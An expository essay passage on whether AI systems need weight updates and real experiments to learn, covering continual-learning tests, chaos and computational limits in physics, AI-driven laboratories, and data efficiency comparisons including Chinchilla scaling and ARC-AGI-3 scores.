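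Many of those Wikipedia changes affected only formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with a cleaned set and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Most of the damage then disappeared. SDFT no longer harmed the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but neither it nor SFT taught the model the new ones. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 in the final month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The original result therefore reflected noisy data more than forgetting, but learning new facts remained difficult.

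Noise also reversed the ranking. GRPO got worse at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a good one. SDFT was right about 62% of the time on future years, but each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would do at least that well on 50 reports about 6% of the time.

In the last experiment, agents worked through chains of steps in web applications such as Gmail, where later steps depended on earlier ones. An agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A program checked the application itself, and a chain counted only if every step succeeded. When the researchers gave the ACE playbook to a 32-billion-weight model, its success rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. They also trained the 8-billion-weight model on successful runs by larger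 models. Before training, it had failed every chain longer than one step. Afterwards it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

Notes and weight changes both helped, but the comparison between them is uneven. The smaller model learned from a stronger teacher's experience, not its own. The playbook came from 25 to 30 chains with none held back for testing, so some of its advice may have been fitted to the chains used to test it. In a side result that bears more directly on long context, how well a model used its context seems to have mattered more than how much it could hold. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can read 1 million tokens, fell from 47% on single steps in Gmail to 7% on three, while DeepSeek V3.2, which can read 128,000, fell from 70% to 30%.

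*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings, which is a fair conclusion for a small model. Tests on a small model can also reveal limits that come from a method's design. For example, In-place TTT discards its changes after each input, so it cannot build up experience at any model size.

It can't show how well the largest models would do with notes, because that depends on how well a model writes and follows them, which is the skill that *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects to improve. It also can't show how much the largest models would forget. The evidence in Hou and colleagues is mixed, with more damage in bigger models under plain fine-tuning and almost none with replay. The weight-changing methods also had only 500 examples and about 16 updates per stage, and a large developer would use far more of both.

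### An experiment that could settle it

Byrnes has described a better test. Developers would train a large model on text from which they had removed linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that builds on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, let it write unlimited notes, and ask it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though nobody had run the test when he proposed it. The test would be expensive because linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics and computing, and a filter that missed some of it would spoil the result.

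The test also needs a second copy of the model, with its weights trained on the same textbooks and replay used to protect what it already knows. Without this comparison, a failure might only mean that the books were too hard or too few. Both copies should then study a second subject that builds on the first, and a third that builds on the second, since Byrnes's argument is about new concepts that rest on other new concepts. If the copy with fixed weights kept up through all three, context could replace weight changes even for new fields of knowledge. Byrnes would be right if that copy did well on the first subject but fell further behind with each later one, while the other copy kept learning.

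## How much can be worked out from data already collected

The four views disagree partly about facts, including how many experiments good reasoning can make unnecessary. A system with fixed weights can still reason at length about what other people have measured. If Ruthenis is right that practice is useful only because it reveals how something works, the answers to many new problems may already be in humanity's records.

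### One design in a million

Suppose exactly one of a million designs works, and the existing data gives no reason to favour any of them. If each test checks a single design, finding the right one takes about 500,000 tests on average. If each test rules out half of the remaining designs, 20 tests are enough, just as 20 fully informative bits could single out one hypothesis among a million. A searcher using yes-or-no tests, however intelligent, cannot get the average much below 20. A searcher who runs no tests has a one in a million chance of choosing correctly.

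Tests can halve the candidates when each result tells us about many designs at once. If the million designs are springs that differ only in stiffness, a spring that is too stiff rules out every stiffer one, so the searcher can start in the middle. A chemist can sometimes mix half the candidates in one tube and see whether anything reacts, if the candidates don't interfere with each other. Halving doesn't work for a lock with a million possible codes, because a wrong code rules out only itself.

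Existing data save the most tests when each test reveals little. If existing records narrow the million designs to 1,000, they save about 499,500 tests on the lock but only ten on the springs. If one test result in ten is wrong, the minimum number of tests needed to search the full million by halving rises from 20 to about 38. Testing cannot find the right design if it was never on the list.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tried a strategy close to halving. A language model proposes several explanations, the system chooses an experiment that should separate them, and the result leads to a new set of explanations. On three sets of problems, the method recovered the underlying laws more often than earlier methods and with fewer experiments. However, every laboratory was simulated, without the noise and breakdowns of a real one, and success depended on the quality of the model's initial explanations.

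### Twelve bounces

Some information isn't in any archive because it concerns details too small to have been worth recording. In a chaotic system, such details soon determine what happens. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a report for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon this occurs on an idealised table. Three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand a distance L of 5 centimetres apart, and the ball never slows down.

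Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of where the planner expects it. It strikes the bumper at a point where the surface has turned by an extra angle of d/R. A bounce doubles that angle, so the ball leaves off course by 2d/R, and by the next bumper it has drifted by

2Ld/R = 2 × 5 × d / 2 = 5d

The error therefore grows fivefold with each bounce. Five is a minimum, because a glancing hit magnifies the error more than a head-on one. An error of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, grows like this:

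| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 0.00001 mm |
| 6 | 0.002 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After twelve bounces the error exceeds the bumper's radius, so the planner can't tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. With a launch accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the planner can predict only about five bounces, and making the launch 100,000 times more accurate adds only seven more. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond the twelfth bounce, however good its simulator.

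Even so, people get very good at pinball. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern's claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. Heninger grants that skilled players mostly avoid the chaos. They catch the ball with a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. This takes some feedback, since they have to see the ball come back, but they don't need to correct its path on the way.

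Another solution is to correct the ball's path continually, which depends entirely on feedback. If a camera can locate the ball to a hundredth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error never grows beyond a twentieth of a millimetre before the next measurement. A fast enough machine could then nudge the ball back on course each time. The longest reply under Heninger's post gives fusion reactors as an existing example. Their plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple controllers hold it in place by reacting quickly enough to make up for poor prediction.

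A player could also measure the table beforehand by rolling a few balls across it or scanning it. This requires observation but no practice at the game, and it reveals dents and worn bumpers, though it can't extend the twelve-bounce limit. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives an example of a method that needs no feedback. A double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but it stays upright if its base vibrates fast enough, without anything sensing where the pendulum is.

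That essay also objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because humans live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work. A critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superhuman AI impossible, but it doesn't show that a long plan can work if every step is fixed in advance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust the seeding every day as the uncertainty grew. The page suggests that brains may be similar, because chaos in groups of neurons typically takes over in less than a second. A perfect copy of someone's brain would then soon stop matching the original, though it might still show what that person usually does. In these cases a planner needs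 to keep watching, which is much less demanding than years of trial and error.

### When the laws are known but the sums are too long

Even without chaos, a planner can know all the relevant laws and still be unable to calculate their consequences. titotal, the computational physicist who answered the falling-apple claim, argues this in a follow-up essay. He accepts that any AI system with internet access can look up the laws of physics, but asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1%. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED.

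The exact answer follows from one equation, but every electron affects every other, so a computer must consider all combinations of their positions. If it divides space into ten steps in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in his example of a salt crystal then have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular approach, density functional theory, replaces the individual electrons with their overall density and estimates the effect of interactions between electrons. titotal compares the simplest version of this theory, LDA, with a more accurate method, GW.

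| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The full version of GW is much more accurate, but is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Current methods therefore can't guarantee an error below 1% for every material with a practical amount of computing. A real block of silicon also contains impurities, and no calculation about pure silicon can reveal which ones. titotal makes the same point with an example about people. An AI system might learn that an employee's password is the name of his first cat, but a week of conversation about other things would give it almost no evidence of the name.

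titotal wrote in 2023 that machine learning mostly sped up these calculations by imitating them, and so reproduced their errors, but that it might also improve the approximation itself. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, did the latter. They trained a network called Skala to supply the uncertain term in density functional theory, using about 400,000 energy differences from slower and far more accurate calculations on molecules. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. That is lower than the error of leading methods that cost more to run.

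Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole before they trust a calculation to predict an experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a weighted average. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 changes it about 160-fold. Skala also learned mainly from molecules in their lowest energy state, whereas band gaps concern excited electrons. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) tests Skala on excited molecules, but even a good result wouldn't settle titotal's question about crystals.

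Other networks predict the forces between atoms directly, without modelling electrons. In *Matlantis-PFP v8*, Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues (2026) explain why copying density functional theory more closely had stopped improving predictions. The usual version of the theory misses measured formation energies by 50 to 200 millielectronvolts per atom, and the best networks already matched that version to within tens of millielectronvolts. So they added 3 million structures calculated with a more accurate version to the 60 million they already had. Their network, a commercial product, now predicts melting points with an average error of about 130 degrees, half the previous figure. Simulating melting for long enough with density functional theory itself would be impractical. But an error of 130 degrees is still too large for an engineer who needs an alloy to survive in a particular engine.

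According to *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026), training data now limit these networks more than their design does. Most of the data describe atoms close to their resting positions, which makes predictions worse for materials under high pressure. More computing can fill some of these gaps without laboratory work, which supports the view that reasoning can replace experiments. But researchers still rely on measurements to judge how far to trust the results. *Errors that matter* (2026), for example, calibrates such networks against experiments to estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

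Simulation is already useful for narrowing a search. Suppose 100 of a million candidate materials are good, and a simulation keeps 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad. That leaves about 10,090 candidates, 90 of them good. A laboratory testing these in random order would need about 110 tests to find a good one, instead of about 10,000. But more than 99% of them would still fail, which fits Luise and colleagues' complaint that screening sends too many bad candidates to the laboratory.

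One commenter under *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* describes a compromise for tiny machines, in which an AI system would build and measure a modest library of structures, then use those measurements to predict the properties of many more. This is compatible with titotal's argument, which does make it unlikely that a system could design a complicated new device on paper and have it work the first time, at least where success depends on details that nobody has measured or can calculate.

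### AlphaFold

Both sides claim support from AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Ruthenis cited it to his critics. Researchers had the sequences and many of the shapes for years without finding a reliable way to predict one from the other. He suspects that existing data may constrain the design of nanotechnology as tightly as they constrained protein shapes.

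His critics can point out that AlphaFold learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures, which laboratories had been measuring since before the archive opened in 1971. It also uses the sequences of related proteins in different species. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless a matching mutation occurs in the other, so parts that change together are probably close together in the folded protein. These patterns are the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary trial and error, which biologists could use just by sequencing the proteins.

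AlphaFold2's weaknesses also suggest how much it depends on such records. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* notes that it is less accurate where two molecules have left no record of evolving together. Antibodies are an important example, because the body makes new ones for each new infection. The study finds that generating more candidate structures raises the chance that one is right, though each tenfold increase adds only about as much as the last. Recognising the right one is harder. *Structural plausibility without binding specificity* tested three prediction tools on 561,800 pairings of small antibodies and possible targets, and found that the tools' confidence scores often failed to distinguish true pairs from false ones.

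AlphaFold3 replaced the part of the program that relied on evolutionary records, so this weakness may shrink. Still, AlphaFold is better evidence of what a system can do with a rich archive than without one. Ruthenis is right that the archive held more than people had extracted, and using it saves an enormous amount of work, since a laboratory can now look up a predicted shape before deciding whether to measure it. His argument is much weaker when he extends it to nanotechnology. Proteins are themselves tiny machines, so their archive would help someone who designs with proteins, but there is no comparable collection of working machines made of anything else.

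### How many rounds discoveries take

How long a search takes can depend more on the number of rounds than on the number of tests. A round is a batch of tests that researchers design before seeing any of its results. In the search among a million designs, researchers could number the designs in binary, which takes 20 digits, and prepare 20 mixtures. The first mixture would contain every design whose first digit is 1, the second every design whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture reacts, the matching digit of the working design's number is 1, and if not, it is 0, so a single round is enough to identify the design.

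Even testing designs one at a time can be quick if a machine runs enough tests a day. According to the equipment maker Carterra, one instrument can test more than 20,000 compounds a day (康, 2026, *AI蛋白質設計大突破 高通量實驗推動藥物研發閉環*, "Breakthrough in AI protein design"). At that rate, 500,000 tests would take 25 days. By contrast, if each round required 20 hours for a culture to grow, 20 successive rounds would take almost 17 days, even with only one test in each.

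Several AI-led discoveries in biology needed only one round of laboratory testing. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that designed nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, against variants of the COVID-19 virus, and another system that proposed new uses for existing drugs. Laboratories confirmed results from both. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) says that such early studies with language-model agents tested their designs only once, at the end.

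These are successes without correction, because the laboratory only confirmed what the systems had already proposed. They show that reasoning over published work can sometimes produce a useful result on the first round. But a round can include many designs and needs only one to work, so this is a lower standard than having to succeed on the first attempt. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* adds that people chose the problems and carried out every experiment, and that at least one celebrated result repeated a finding a laboratory had already made but not yet published.

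In *AIntibody*, Erasmus, Spector and colleagues set up a contest of the same name to test computer-designed antibodies in the laboratory. According to a news report by 康, 70% of the sequences designed from scratch bound to their target, and 63% passed an assessment of whether they could be made into drugs. The strongest bound extremely tightly, at a concentration of 2.9 trillionths of a mole per litre. But when entrants had to rank sequences by computer alone, they did worse than random selection. As with confidence scores, the software could produce good candidates but couldn't pick them out. The news report also promotes Carterra's instruments, and the Carterra scientist it quotes, Daniel Bedinger, is a co-author of the contest paper.

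Other systems use the results of one experiment to choose the next. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) announced one that studies brewer's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It began with a great deal of existing knowledge. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that a program searched about 60,000 recorded relationships for patterns, which the team combined with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers then selected hypotheses about five amino acids for robots to test.

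The iXBT article *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) ("Scientists launch an AI laboratory") reports that the system correctly predicted that arginine would strengthen the effect of caffeine, which slows yeast growth. It also predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine clearly protected the cells. In tests with formic acid, a control substance sometimes had as much effect as the amino acid, so the researchers didn't count those results as confirmation. The system used failed experiments to decide what to try next.

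The lysine result shows that a prediction from existing data can have the wrong sign even for yeast, one of the most thoroughly studied organisms in biology. But a stronger reasoner might have got it right from the same 60,000 relationships. The hypotheses came from a search for logical rules, and GPT-4o, the language model that planned the experiments, is more than two years old.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* describes agents that design short strands of DNA to bind a target, study their failures and change their strategy over several rounds. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes Robin, a system that identified two possible treatments for an eye disease, ripasudil and KL001, and accepted them only after laboratory tests. In materials science, A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds.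 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that A-Lab combines recipes from published papers with active learning, in which earlier results determine the next attempt. A-Lab's designers evidently expected the published recipes to need correction.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why progress in biomedicine is slower than in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost for free. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer. Good reasoning is therefore more valuable, since each round of testing avoided saves time and money, but an AI system also has fewer results to learn from.

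### A fair comparison

These results don't show how much further rounds would have added to the one-round successes, or whether a better reasoner would have needed the several rounds that other systems ran. A proper test would have the same AI system submit 1,000 designs at once in one condition and ten batches of 100 in the other, seeing the results of each batch before designing the next. Before either condition began, the system would name the single design it thought most likely to work. The test would also need randomly chosen designs as a baseline, as the ranking part of AIntibody shows.

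*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) has some of the right features. General-purpose agents choose which measurements to request from a simulated laboratory, see only the results they request, and are graded on the scientific model they produce. But most of those results come from published experiments, so they may be in an agent's training data. New measurements on undisclosed targets, as in a contest like AIntibody, would avoid this problem. Half of the targets should resemble molecules well represented in existing archives, and half should not.

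The organisers would then repeat the test with each new generation of AI models. If the design a model names in advance eventually worked about as often as its best design after ten batches, even for the unfamiliar targets, reasoning would be replacing experiments in that field. If stronger models still gained just as much from seeing their results, the missing information would have to come from the laboratory.

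## How many examples AI systems need to learn something new

When an AI system can't find an answer in existing records or work it out by reasoning, it has to learn from new examples or its own attempts. The fewer of these it needs, the more sample-efficient it is. People may not have time to react if a system masters an unfamiliar task after three failures, whereas a system that needs three million would have to make most of them in a simulator or where people could see them.

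### A person's words and a model's tokens

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He thinks it is unclear whether they have become much more efficient learners. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. A leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

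| Tokens in training | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is true only near the top of his range. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), which takes the opposite view, lists open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times as many as a person encounters. But even a 50,000-fold difference is very large, so the exaggeration barely weakens his argument.

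A bigger problem is that models and people learn different amounts. A model learns dozens of languages and at least the basics of most subjects, which no person does. If it learned 1,000 times as much as a person, it would have used 50 to 1,000 times as much text per thing learned. Nobody knows how to measure that breadth, but it clearly accounts for some of the extra data.

### What a larger model could save

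Larger models learn more from each token, so a model the size of a brain might close the gap with people. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion weights and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times as large.

He replies with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a language model's loss, L, from the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

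L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the error from the part of text that no model could predict, the second is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text.

The computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use a larger model only by training it on less text. Making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter lowers the second term by about 0.34% and raises the third by about 0.28%. At the best split, called the compute-optimal point, the two terms change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so 0.34 times the second term equals 0.28 times the third. This holds for a model with 15 billion weights and 1.2 trillion tokens, because 0.34 × 0.14 and 0.28 × 0.17 are both about 0.048.

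| | 15 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens | Unlimited weights, 140 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable part | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from too few weights | 0.14 | 0 |
| Error from too little text | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With unlimited weights, the second term vanishes. The developer can then cut the text until the third term has grown from 0.17 to 0.31, or 1.82 times, without making the model any worse. Since that term depends on D only to the power 0.28, the text can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. The answer is the same for any budget, because it depends only on the two exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28:

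saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Patel rounds this to about 10 and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The best-known correction bears him out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original team's fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

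which lowers the saving to about 7.1 times. Unlimited weights would therefore shrink a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000- or 7,000-fold.

### What the formula leaves out

Patel's arithmetic is right, but the formula gives 8.5 only for a model at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If the model with 15 billion weights had been trained on 12 trillion tokens, unlimited weights would have cut the text it needed by a factor of about 29, which is still far below 50,000.

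The formula is also based on models with at most about 16 billion weights, so letting N grow without limit extrapolates far beyond the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the method it gives for splitting a computing budget, but this is an easier test than extrapolating to unlimited N. *Skaling* (2026) drops the assumption that weights and text contribute separately to the loss, and its formula predicts the results of other training runs more accurately than Chinchilla's.

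The formula also doesn't account for better use of the same text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that reading a text up to four times is almost as good as reading the same total amount of new text. It also describes a method by Yang and colleagues in which a model learns to write documents related to those it already has, then trains on them. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced. Developers have had little reason to use such methods while new text was cheap.

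The most serious limitation is that the formula measures how well a model predicts the next token, a task people are bad at. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that even GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, seems to do it better than humans. Patel concludes from the formula that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether", but nobody has placed people on this curve, because they don't learn to predict tokens with low loss from the 200 million they encounter. The formula doesn't support the hope that size alone will close the gap, but it doesn't rule it out either, because a small improvement in loss could let a model learn a new task much faster.

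Gwern thinks that size matters, but only when combined with a different way of training. In his view, ordinary training quickly settles on a solution full of memorised details and shortcuts. If a far larger network took big, disruptive steps while training on a small and varied set of texts, those steps would keep knocking it out of such solutions until it found one that captured the general rule, as happens in grokking. This would explain why people forget nearly everything they read but cope well with new situations, while models can recite whole pages and still make baffling mistakes. To test the idea, he proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about as many words as a child hears. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and grokking in small networks is weak evidence for it. If he is right, Chinchilla's constants reflect how developers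 choose to train networks, and they don't set a limit on what networks can do.

### Evolution as earlier training

Many people think Patel's comparison is unfair because evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years before any child was born. He answers that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion base pairs take up only 750 megabytes at two bits each. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up about 5 terabytes even at one byte per weight. So a child can't inherit anything like a trained network, and Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning.

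He is right about storage, but a small amount of advance information can replace many examples. The model that converts yards to feet could learn from a single example because its designer had already decided that it would multiply by a fixed number. A learner that treated each length as a separate fact would need an example for every length. A decision like the designer's takes so little space to store that a genome has room for millions of them.

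*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn a task. The researchers disguised the visual cues in a simple platform game by replacing objects with plain blocks, adding distracting ones, and covering the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders worked. With the main cues gone, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20, and they explored almost at random. Most of the changes had little effect on a program that learned the game by trial and error, since it had never used those cues. People who are new to a game therefore already have useful knowledge, though the experiment can't separate what they inherited from what they learned in childhood.

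Patel replies more convincingly that even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only substitute for evolution, a pretrained model should then learn new skills as easily as an educated person does, and he thinks it doesn't.

### Counting what children see

Another objection is that children learn from their senses as well as from words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. Over 12 years of waking life, this adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at four bits per token. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

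One of Patel's estimates also includes the senses, but it is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, roughly a thousandth of what a model gets. The two estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to discount repetition. For example, the first method counts more than 40 billion bits for someone who stares at a wall for an hour, even though they learn almost nothing from it.

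People who are blind from birth provide better evidence than either estimate. Byrnes, commenting under the post, guesses that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. Yet people who have never seen are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on sight. If a child can lose that much data with so little effect, the amount of data can't be what makes people learn quickly. Patel makes the same argument about deaf people, but it is weaker because a deaf child in a signing family may see as much language as other children hear.

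Children also choose what to look at and can ask about what they don't understand. In theory, choosing one's own examples could explain the whole gap, since a well-chosen question can rule out half the possibilities. Gwern doubts that it does, because children often choose badly, with some watching the same video hundreds of times.

### Adding a skill to a trained model

The fairest comparison is between an educated person and a model that has finished pretraining, and the gap in how many examples they need sometimes disappears. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Gwern mentions an experiment in which models learned to translate an unknown language from a book about it. Explaining results like these doesn't require 50,000 people's worth of reading. However, the model loses what it has learned unless something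 stores it.

However, such tasks resemble many things the model has already read. Patel points to skills that can't be learned just by reading a manual. For each of these skills, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts for worked examples. A model may also attempt every practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

AI systems need many examples partly because they get so little information from each grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and on long tasks a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one. Reinforcement learning on such tasks can therefore yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. An accountant who learns only that her forecast is wrong also gets one bit, but she can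 look back through the spreadsheet, find the faulty cell and avoid that mistake from then on.

However, the amount companies spend on training a skill doesn't show the minimum they needed to spend. Because the cost is spread over so many uses, it is profitable to keep training a model long after it reaches the level of a competent beginner. Patel's figures are good evidence that reliable professional skill takes a lot of data under current methods, but weaker evidence about how many attempts a model needs before it can do something at all.

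Driving shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the learning method from other factors, such as the size of the network. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles. Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of life count as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 times as much data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes this to the computers in the cars. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, while the brain has some 150 trillion synapses. By Chinchilla's logic, a network that small needs more data to compensate for its size. Byrnes replies that nobody has a general learning program, of any size, that could spend 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks somebody would have used such a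 program if it existed, because that would have been far easier than what the companies did. The post's author disagrees about how easy it would have been, but accepts that some of the necessary ideas are missing.

One of those ideas may be the use of world models. A network first learns to predict what will happen after each possible action, then practises on its own predictions instead of the real task. EfficientZero V2, one such program, played Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours each. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games, but in Private Eye, a detective game that requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100 points against a person's 70,000 or so. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training.

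Both programs need fewer real examples because they use more computing power on each. Byrnes thinks the rehearsal should count in any comparison with the brain, because a person replaying a chess game in their head isn't taking in anything new. That is reasonable for understanding how brains work, but only the real attempts matter for working out how often a system would have to fail where someone could see it.

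### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark counts real attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, in line with his definition of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

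Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they saw them. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can solve all of them. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions used by the players who completed it.

The AI system's score for the level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions that player needed and a is the number the system needs. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

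| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| A quarter more | 64% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

The test stops a system that exceeds five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gives a top score of 0.37% because ARC Prize first used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players.) The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September 2026,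 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that determines its tools and what it retains between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

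Memory had already made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, whereas the official software discarded its reasoning after every action. (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls this a tripling, so the starting score was probably higher than 7.8% and came from a different set of games.) Chollet accepts such settings as long as they weren't designed for the benchmark and every customer can use them.

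The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models. The higher score seems more relevant to whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar rules as quickly as a person, because the human players could also remember their own reasoning. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the second harness. On this kind of task, AI no longer needs more real attempts than people do.

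### Whether the games were unfamiliar

A model may seem to learn a new game quickly because it has already trained on similar ones. A company could generate millions of such games and train a model on them before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering for the colours in a puzzle, although nobody had told it the numbering or which benchmark it was taking. The foundation has therefore kept 110 of the new games private and made them different from the 25 public ones.

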